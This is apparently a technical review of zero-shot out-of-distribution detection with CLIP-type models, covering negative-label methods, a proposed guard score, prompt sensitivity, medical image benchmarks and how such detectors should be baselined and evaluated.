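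Energy's success on EuroSAT shows that it can tell satellite images from ordinary photographs, but a user of satellite images is more likely to encounter an unlisted type of land than an ordinary photograph. In a test by Noda and colleagues where the known and unknown images both came from satellites, all nine detectors were close to chance.

In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) use the term "zero-shot shift" for known images unlike those CLIP handles well. They held out some classes from a texture collection to serve as unknowns. CLIP did very poorly with class names alone, while a small network trained on the known textures did much better. Their remedy averages the class probabilities of three classifiers, namely CLIP, one trained on CLIP's image features, and an ordinary trained network, so it needs labelled images of the known classes.

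### Changing the model

Changing the model can also change the ranking. De la Jara and colleagues compared the five class-name detectors on thirteen units, counting six styles of one collection as a single unit. The best detector changed with the model on seven of the thirteen.

One difference between MCM and maximum logit did hold for all three models. The figures are FPR95.

| Model | ImageNet-1k, MCM | ImageNet-1k, maximum logit | Average of 13, MCM | Average of 13, maximum logit |
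|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 60.7% | 75.7% | 48.2% | 41.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 52.1% | 55.8% | 47.4% | 31.1% |
| Perception Encoder | 51.1% | 60.0% | 36.1% | 27.1% |

With every model, MCM is better on ImageNet-1k but maximum logit is better on average. This doesn't make maximum logit the safer choice in general, because eight of the thirteen units are reference-shift tests. Several of these pair a narrow class list, such as pets or dishes, with unrelated photographs, which favours a score that measures level, like maximum logit.

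*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* found a similar reversal between models when only the unknown images changed. It compared six models with ImageNet-1k as the class list. ALIGN had the lowest FPR95 on iNaturalist's plants (4.6%) but the highest on Textures (60.7%). The ResNet-50 version of CLIP had the highest on iNaturalist (24.1%) and the lowest on Textures (39.2%).

### The same negative labels everywhere

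NegLabel's negative labels change little between datasets, even though it selects them separately for each class list. De la Jara and colleagues found that between 89.5% and 93.0% of the words chosen for other datasets were also in the selection for ImageNet. NegLabel selects the words farthest from the class list, and words far from one list of everyday nouns are probably far from most others.

NegLabel used nearly the same words on each dataset, but its results varied widely. Compared with MCM, it lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet-1k but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on MNIST.

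De la Jara and colleagues blame WordNet's coverage rather than the way NegLabel selects words from it. This is doubtful for CIFAR-100. One of its sets of unknown images is CIFAR-10, and WordNet contains all ten CIFAR-10 class names. Adding exactly those names greatly improved detection in Fort and colleagues' test of this pair. NegLabel's selection for ImageNet should leave out "dog" because it is close to ImageNet's many dog breeds, and a selection that is about 90% the same may well leave it out too. WordNet would then contain the useful words, but NegLabel would not select them.

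Despite these two failures, NegLabel beats MCM on 13 of the 16 datasets, including EuroSAT. The exceptions are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the only datasets whose unknown images do not come from ImageNet's OpenOOD sets. NegLabel's performance may therefore depend more on the unknown images than on the classes the user lists. But image size could also explain the exceptions, because all three datasets contain very small images. The audit cannot separate the two explanations.

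Peng and colleagues found that NegLabel still works well when the in-distribution images change but their classes still come from ImageNet. They tested three sets of images: photographs that classifiers often mislabel, pictures in other styles, and a newly collected version of the validation set. MCM's performance dropped sharply, and NegLabel did far better than it on all three.

### A guard that checks level and sharpness

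If some datasets need level and others need sharpness, a detector could check both. De la Jara and colleagues propose the Complementary Evidence Guard, which wraps around an existing detector:

1. Run the model on 1,000 unlabelled ID images. Record the base detector's score, the level and the sharpness of each, using both the whole image and its patches.
2. For a new image $x$, find the percentile of each of the three values among those ID images. Call these $U_B(x)$, $U_L(x)$ and $U_S(x)$.
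3. Use the lowest percentile as the new score:

$$G(x) = \min\{U_B(x),\, U_L(x),\, U_S(x)\}$$

4. Choose a threshold using another 1,000 ID images, and accept $x$ if $G(x)$ reaches it.

An image at the 60th percentile for MCM, the 50th for sharpness and the 1st for level gets a score of 1%, so the guard will probably reject it. A high value on one measure cannot make up for a very low value on another.

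The main test uses the five native datasets. It averages results across the two ImageNet datasets and across the two CIFAR datasets, then weights ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally. The table shows FPR95 before and after adding the guard to detectors that use CLIP-B/16.

| Base detector | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.0% → 53.9% | 82.4% → 56.8% | 30.8% → 16.0% | 42.6% → 30.5% |
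| Maximum logit | 72.7% → 54.3% | 61.5% → 52.6% | 23.5% → 15.8% | 40.2% → 30.1% |
| Energy | 97.0% → 56.9% | 77.9% → 57.2% | 34.4% → 16.0% | 68.0% → 32.1% |
| GL-MCM | 53.1% → 52.7% | 67.8% → 53.6% | 31.2% → 14.0% | 38.1% → 28.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6% → 57.3% | 37.7% → 31.3% | 0.2% → 0.4% | 40.0% → 21.7% |
| NegLabel | 46.2% → 46.0% | 88.7% → 59.4% | 69.0% → 15.8% | 56.4% → 29.2% |
| CSP | 41.5% → 42.3% | 81.1% → 54.9% | 56.7% → 15.4% | 48.6% → 27.4% |

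The guard helps most where the base detector was failing. It does almost nothing for the three best detectors on ImageNet-1k, and even with the guard they accept 42% to 53% of the unknown images there. MNIST counts for a third of the average, although CLIP classifies only 38% of the digits correctly. The guard still lowers MCM's average from 48.5% to 37.8% when MNIST is excluded.

### What the controls rule out

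The drawback of taking a minimum is that each extra check rejects some ID images, so every check has to be looser to keep 95% of them. If the three percentiles were independent, each check could reject only the lowest 1.7% of ID images, because $0.983^3 \approx 0.95$, compared with 5% for a single check.

As a control, De la Jara and colleagues replaced level and sharpness with random numbers, which raised MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 54.1%. Using entropy and variance instead also raised it. Since these controls also added checks and calibrated on ID images, those steps alone don't explain the guard's gain.

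The controls do not show that MCM needs both additions, since level alone comes within 1.5 points of the full guard. Patches matter more, because a guard that uses only whole-image values reaches 35.8%. The minimum is not essential either. Simes' and Fisher's rules, two standard statistical methods for combining such percentiles, gave 29.9% and 30.0%.

### Where the guard fails

The guard was less reliable with other models. With its settings fixed in advance, it improved MCM's average for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder but made MCM worse on four of the ten tests and probably on a fifth. In the wider comparison, with SigLIP 2, it raised MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 52.1% to 58.5% and made maximum logit worse on average.

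Across nine models, five datasets and three base detectors, the guard improved 76 of 135 results and worsened 55, one of them by 16 points. A milder version gives two-thirds of the weight to the base detector's percentile and one-third to the guard's score. It improved 110 results and worsened none by more than about a point, but its average gain was only 1.5 points. De la Jara and colleagues chose these weights after seeing the failures, so this result needs confirmation on new data.

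On EuroSAT, the guard lowered FPR95 from 99.6% to 65.0% for MCM but raised it from 16.8% to 24.1% for energy. With MCM as the base, the guard still accepted 99% of iNaturalist's plants. It cannot reject an unknown image whose level and sharpness both look normal.

The guard also needs 2,000 unlabelled ID images, so it is not strictly zero-shot.

### Prompt wording and image noise

Even with the same model and class list, results can depend on how the prompts are worded. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* tested a version of MCM that adds generic prompts, such as "an unrelated object", to the softmax in equal number to the class names. With CLIP-B/16, this version had an average FPR95 of 32.9% on the standard ImageNet test.

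The study reworded the class prompts with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, then measured how far their text vectors moved. AUROC tended to fall more when the vectors moved farther, with a correlation of −0.42. Distance therefore explains only about 18% of the variation in AUROC, and users can't rely on it to predict whether a particular wording will hurt detection. Rewording can have a large effect, and in one case a plainer prompt raised NegLabel's FPR95 by 11 points.

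Image noise mattered less. The study added increasing amounts of noise and blur to both known and unknown images, and AUROC stayed nearly level for most kinds. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered it more. Even when AUROC is stable, a threshold set on clean images may need to change, because noise that lowers every score equally leaves AUROC the same but causes more known images to be rejected.

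The study concludes that these detectors are robust to image noise and fragile to changes in text. However, there is no common scale for comparing the two, such as an amount of blur equivalent to one paraphrase. The study also warns about typing errors and deliberate attacks on prompts, but the experiments it offers as evidence varied only the length and vocabulary of the generic prompts.

Another experiment used a broader category name as a negative prompt, such as "pet" when the class list contained cat and dog breeds. Detection became much worse on all four datasets tested. "Pet" correctly describes every known image in that case, though the study calls the result counter-intuitive. Ansari and colleagues removed narrower versions of listed names from the negative labels, and broader ones evidently need removing too.

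Prompts had a larger effect in Islam and colleagues' chest X-ray test. When they used the medical model UniMedCLIP and described the known classes with eight prompts instead of two, MCM's AUROC for rejecting everyday photographs rose from 27.6% to 84.6%. Its AUROC for rejecting X-rays with unlisted findings stayed at 54.2%.

### Medical images

In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on three medical specialties, with a different model for each. They also wrote "hierarchical" prompts, which add details such as the scan type, body part and appearance of the disease. The table gives AUROC. The five-level prompts use MCM's score.

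| Model and known images | Score | Unlisted conditions | Listed conditions, different kind of image | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, retinal photographs | MCM | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
| | Maximum logit | 40.3% | 42.8% | 73.8% |
| | Five-level prompts | 66.7% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-rays | MCM | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| | Maximum logit | 44.0% | 62.5% | 47.2% |
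| | Five-level prompts | 71.1% | 82.5% | 35.1% |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | MCM | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| | Maximum logit | 60.9% | 38.1% | 83.2% |
| | Five-level prompts | 63.0% | 37.5% | 59.3% |

In every specialty, MCM is barely better than guessing at rejecting unlisted conditions. Detailed prompts help reject these conditions, but they make UniMedCLIP worse at rejecting everyday photographs. Maximum logit rejects unlisted conditions and everyday photographs better than MCM only with QuiltNet. Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model can reject obviously irrelevant images. An ordinary CLIP model could not classify the medical images, yet it separated them from everyday photographs with an AUROC of 99%.

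This benchmark conflicts with the class-list definition in two ways. First, it counts listed conditions as OOD if they appear in a different kind of image, such as a CT scan instead of an X-ray. A high AUROC in that column is good only if the clinic wants such images rejected. Second, the X-ray test treats COVID-19 pneumonia as unlisted, although "pneumonia" is on the class list. Those images are ID by the class-list definition, so the 71.1% does not measure detection of an unlisted disease.

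Learning from the test stream has improved detection on the retinal images. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) stores the vectors of confidently classified test images and averages them for each class. It then combines MCM's score with a new image's distance from the nearest average. AUROC rose from 53.9% to 62.7% on unlisted eye diseases and from 42.4% to 66.3% on wide-field photographs of the listed ones. The larger gain is again on images that count as ID under the class-list definition, here the wide-field photographs. FPR95 on unlisted diseases was still 79.0%.

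Das and colleagues also report gains on chest X-rays and tissue images. The largest gains were again for listed conditions in images that look different, where AUROC rose from 44.7% to 90.4% on X-rays and from 45.3% to 84.2% on tissue. Islam and colleagues got more mixed results when they ran the method's successor, PROTON+, with UniMedCLIP. With two prompts, it flagged children's chest X-rays with an AUROC of 93.9%, against 46.8% for MCM. On X-rays with unlisted findings, its AUROC was 61.4% with two prompts and 49.9% with eight, against 54.2% for MCM. On tumour tissue, its near-OOD AUROC was 47.0%, about the same as MCM's 47.3%.

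Very high scores on medical images can partly reflect differences in where the images came from. Islam and colleagues' own method, CLASP, reached an AUROC of 99.97% at separating healthy brain scans from scans with tumours, compared with 38.9% for MCM. But the healthy scans came from one collection and the tumour scans from another, so CLASP may have detected differences in scanners or image processing. Testing CLASP on healthy and tumour scans from the same hospital would show how much of the score comes from the tumours.

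## What should a new zero-shot method be compared with?

A baseline is a simple method that a new one has to beat, and its purpose is to rule out other explanations for a good result. If a new detector lowers FPR95 from 44% to 30%, the gain may come from the new idea, but it may also come from a better image encoder, extra data or settings that the researchers chose using the test sets. Ruling out each of these alternatives requires a separate comparison.

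| Other explanation for the gain | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| a stronger encoder | an old score, such as MCM, on the same encoder |
| images of the listed classes | a simple detector that learns from the same images |
| visual features, without any help from text | a model that has never seen text |
| extra names or components of any kind | the same number of random ones |
| settings that happen to suit the test sets | unknown images from a collection that played no part in tuning |

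The comparison methods should also use the same resources as the new one. MCM is a fair baseline for a detector that uses only class names, but not for one that learns from ID images or from the test stream.

### The same score on a stronger encoder

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested several scores on three versions of CLIP, with ImageNet-1k as the class list. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD images. CLIP-B/32 uses larger patches than CLIP-B/16, so it needs less compute.

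| Score | Near, B/32 | Near, B/16 | Near, L/14 | Far, B/32 | Far, B/16 | Far, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 68.1% | 68.9% | 73.3% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| GL-MCM | 69.4% | 71.0% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| NegLabel | 70.7% | 73.2% | 77.9% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

On near-OOD images, MCM with CLIP-L/14 matches NegLabel with CLIP-B/16. If a researcher tested a new score with CLIP-L/14 but copied NegLabel's result with CLIP-B/16, the new score could appear to match NegLabel even if it were no better than MCM. On far-OOD images, a larger encoder hardly helps MCM, so NegLabel's lead there comes from the method.

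*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 image encoders on four benchmarks. Each encoder classified in-distribution (ID) images using the 20 most similar training images, and detected out-of-distribution images using their similarity to the nearest training image. Among the CLIP models, ID classification accuracy explained at least 92% of the variation in detection AUROC on every benchmark.

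In 2021, Vaze and colleagues reported a similar link for conventional classifiers. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) also found that three detectors improved almost linearly with the accuracy of the network they monitored.

Adaloglou and colleagues' detector uses ID images rather than class names, so the result may not apply exactly to MCM. But the results in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* suggest that the pattern also holds for MCM. Across its eight VLMs, accuracy explains about 83% of the variation in the best FPR95 achieved with class names alone. Accuracy is less informative when models have similar accuracies. Four of the supervised classifiers in the same study have accuracies between 89.1% and 89.3%, yet their best FPR95 ranges from 68.7% to 73.3%.

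A baseline's settings can also matter. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 negative labels for NegLabel, while *Fi-ImageNet-1k* uses 5,000 and *ClusterMine* (2025) uses 40,000. A new encoder may need a different number, so changing it can make the comparison fairer, but a paper that does this should report the original setting too.

### Detectors that use no text

A user who has labelled images may not need a zero-shot method. The table compares the FPR95 of NegRefine, one of the stronger methods that use only names, with that of EVA02-L, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The NegRefine figures are from Ansari and colleagues, and the EVA02-L figures are from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

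| Unknown images | NegRefine with CLIP-B/16 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 23.9% | 5.8% |
| Clean | 33.2% | 12.2% |
| NINCO | 62.0% | 16.9% |

EVA02-L is twice as large, it was trained on labelled images of all the listed classes, and its figures use the best of 21 scores for each test set. The comparison shows how much a user with labelled images could lose by choosing a zero-shot method, but given these advantages, it doesn't show that NegRefine is a poor one.

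Even an old network can be a strong baseline. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-50 with SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before scoring, has an AUROC of 81.4% on near-OOD images and 96.5% on far-OOD ones. NegLabel with CLIP-L/14 scores lower on both.

Other comparisons need no labels. The DINO models learn visual features from images alone, without class labels or captions. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the feature vectors of unlabelled ID images. They then scored a new image with vector $z$ by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

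$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

They compared this with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the same vectors. The table gives average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO, with ImageNet-200 as the known classes.

| Encoder | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| DINOv3, base | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3, large | 88.7% | 88.2% |

With the large encoder, the choice of detector makes almost no difference. The same was true for text on CLINC150. With BERT, an older language model, Mahalanobis distance reached 79.1% and ReSCOPED reached 81.5%, but with Qwen3-4B they reached 90.3% and 90.0%.

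On the same ImageNet-200 test, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report 88.8% for NegLabel with CLIP-L/14, so a detector without text can do equally well. But it needs ID images, and it can't adapt to a new class list as easily. To stop accepting huskies, a CLIP user deletes one name, while a user of the Mahalanobis detector has to find and remove every husky from an unlabelled collection. Under Yang and colleagues' theory of label blindness, such a detector can also fail when its features don't reflect the user's classes.

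*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested base-sized encoders on the standard ImageNet test. DINOv2 with nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 54.2% for the SigLIP-type model. The paper also reports 8.9% for DINOv2 on ImageNet-O and NINCO. This figure is doubtful, because these sets are supposed to be harder and the much stronger EVA02-L has 18.0% and 16.9% on them.

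CLIP and DINO learned from different images, so a performance gap between them doesn't by itself measure the value of text. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of model with the same data and architecture. CLIP's features captured more about object categories, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. The paper did not test OOD detection, but sensitivity to style might help DINO on test sets whose unknown images come from a different source than the known ones.

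### Cheap combinations

COOkeD, by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, averages the probabilities from zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe (a linear classifier on CLIP's image features) and an ordinary trained network. It scores each image by the entropy of that average. The table gives near-OOD AUROC with CLIP-B/16 and a ResNet-50. For satellite images and textures, the unknown images come from held-out classes of the same dataset.

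| Method | Satellite images | Textures | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 71.9% | 61.8% | 68.9% |
| NegLabel | 65.9% | 55.0% | 73.2% |
| CLIP and ResNet-50 | 85.3% | 71.9% | 76.7% |
| COOkeD (all three) | 92.5% | 79.4% | 76.3% |

COOkeD helps most where CLIP is weak. NegLabel is worse than MCM on both specialised datasets, probably because its distant words don't describe unlisted kinds of land or texture.

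The linear probe alone is sometimes as good as COOkeD. With CLIP-L/14, the probe's AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images, is 90.2% on textures and 87.2% on ImageNet-1k. COOkeD with a small ResNet-18 has 89.1% and 87.8%. The probe has 0.8 million trained weights and COOkeD has 12.5 million, so any method that uses labelled ID images should first have to beat the probe.

If the ID images have no labels, CLIP can supply them. Adaloglou and colleagues had CLIP label the training images using the class names, then trained a linear layer on those labels. With their largest CLIP model, this raised the average AUROC on five ImageNet tests by 3.4 points over the previous best method. This method is a natural baseline for detectors that use class names and unlabelled ID images.

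### Random controls and tuned settings

A control replaces the meaningful part of a method with a meaningless one and keeps everything else the same. For negative labels, the control uses the same number of random dictionary words, with the same prompt and grouping. Random words provided about half of NegLabel's gain over MCM, and even random letter strings removed many of CLIP's errors. Comparing against a baseline with no negative labels would therefore exaggerate the value of choosing them carefully. When a language model writes names for each image, a suitable control would give each image the names written for a different image.

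Random controls don't reveal whether a method has adapted to its test sets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this adaptation in conventional classifiers. They fitted a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. They then fitted it on other OOD datasets and tested it on the same images. The table gives the average AUROC for both procedures.

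| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset → new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset → new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.1% → 89.1% | 80.8% → 80.8% |
| one constant | 89.9% → 89.4% | 82.3% → 80.8% |
| weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.1% → 90.2% | 85.2% → 80.4% |
| weights for every feature | 98.9% → 91.7% | 94.5% → 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the detector with the most freedom seems to gain almost 14 points. On a new dataset, it does 6 points worse than a detector that fits nothing, because it has learned to recognise one dataset rather than unfamiliar classes in general. This problem can't be found by testing on new images from the same dataset.

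The number of weights was not the main cause of the inflated results. In one control, Lee and Kang gave the detector an image's distances from every class, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Both versions contain the same numbers, but only the fixed order shows which class the image is close to. The fixed order inflated the results more on every network.

Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's separate validation images did not inflate results. A researcher could choose the number of negative labels the same way. Lee and Kang did not test VLMs, but detectors that learn negative labels from a test stream face a similar risk. TINS, for example, did much worse on textures after it adapted to plants and scenes.

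### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues extend their objection to the softmax score to every detector built on a classifier that has learned only the listed classes. They argue that neither doubt about the label nor unusual features show that an image belongs to another class, and that a better score can't fix this. They support the argument with several experiments:

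- **Ambiguous known images.** Some ImageNet images show several listed classes, which makes a classifier unsure although they are ID. Scores based on logits separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.
- **Missing information.** They trained a linear classifier on examples of both known and unknown images to see how much the features could reveal. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest DINOv2 model fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.
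- **Irrelevant information.** Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others.

A non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, so they go too far in calling the second kind of error irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

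An obvious remedy is to add an "unseen" class during training, but this can fail on new objects that resemble the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Modelling the known images more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an image is unknown as

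$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

A model of known images provides only $p(x\mid\text{ID})$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known values drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and unknown ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known values assigns −2 and 2 the same density and has an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger values as more likely to be unknown gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the unknown values lie.

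The argument applies only partly to MCM, because CLIP has learned about far more than the listed classes. But MCM still compares the listed names only with one another, so it can also treat an image that matches two of them about equally well as if it matched none of them.

NegLabel comes closer to measuring the right thing. Its score compares how well an image matches the listed names with how well it matches other names, much like the ratio in Bayes' rule. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend such ratios as a principled method that uses a stand-in for the unknown data. The stand-in is hard to choose, as with the "unseen" class. NegLabel did far better on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* with the correct names than with generated siblings, so its main problem is that nobody knows the correct names in advance.

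Balachandran largely agrees with Li and colleagues. In 19 tests without leaks, classifiers given OOD examples reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched them. But Balachandran adds that a leak, like the one in the document test, can exaggerate the problem.

Results with stronger encoders indirectly address Li and colleagues' argument. Barkley and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 90.8% on NINCO with the large DINOv3 model, although it measures only how unusual an image's features are. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps. Their argument explains why some errors remain, but not how many, so supervised classifiers still belong in the comparison.

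### When unknown images are rare

A method can score well on AUROC and FPR95 and still raise many false alarms. The best combination in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, SigLIP 2 with generated sibling names, has an FPR95 of about 51%. Suppose it receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD. It catches 49 of the 100 OOD images but also rejects 5% of the 9,900 known ones, which is 495, so only 49 of its 544 alarms are real.

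| Share of images that are OOD | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,450 | 250 | 91% |
| 10% | 490 | 450 | 52% |
| 1% | 49 | 495 | 9% |

Even a detector with an FPR95 of 0% would raise 595 alarms at this threshold, only 100 of them real. A user with few unknown images needs a threshold that rejects far fewer known ones. Half of the alarms would be real if the detector caught the same 49 unknown images while rejecting only 0.5% of known ones. FPR95 doesn't measure whether it can do this, and AUROC averages over many thresholds that this user would never choose. Papers should therefore also report how many unknown images a detector catches when it rejects 1% or 0.1% of known images.

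ID accuracy matters too. SigLIP 2 labels 88.6% of the known images correctly, so about 1,130 of the 9,900 would get a wrong label. Even if all 495 false alarms were among these, more than 600 wrongly labelled known images would still pass the detector, compared with 51 unknown images.

Ranking methods by detection score alone can also put the worse classifier first. On OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list an AUROC of 76.8% for a ResNet-50 with SCALE and 75.4% for COOkeD with CLIP-L/14. But the ResNet-50 labels only 54% of the known images correctly, compared with 74% for COOkeD.

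The time and money that methods require vary enough to affect which one is practical. COOkeD runs two image networks for every image. Adaloglou and colleagues measured 1,382 images per second on one graphics processor with a ViT-B/16, and 78 with the much larger ViT-G/14. A paper should give the time per image, the amount of training and any charges for calling a language model.

Confidence intervals show whether a difference could be due to chance. The number of OOD images determines most of the uncertainty in FPR95, but detectors that learn from ID images also depend on which images they happened to get. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, resampled these images 200 times and measured how much each score changed. For a detector that measures distance from the nearest class average, the standard deviation of the score is roughly

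$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images of the nearest class and $\sigma$ is the spread of that class in the direction of the new image. With 16 images per class, such a score is 2.5 times as variable as with 100. If a score lies $2T$ from the threshold, another sample of ID images would reverse the decision about 2% of the time. At half that distance, it would do so about 16% of the time. A method that learns from a few images per class should therefore report results for several random selections of those images.
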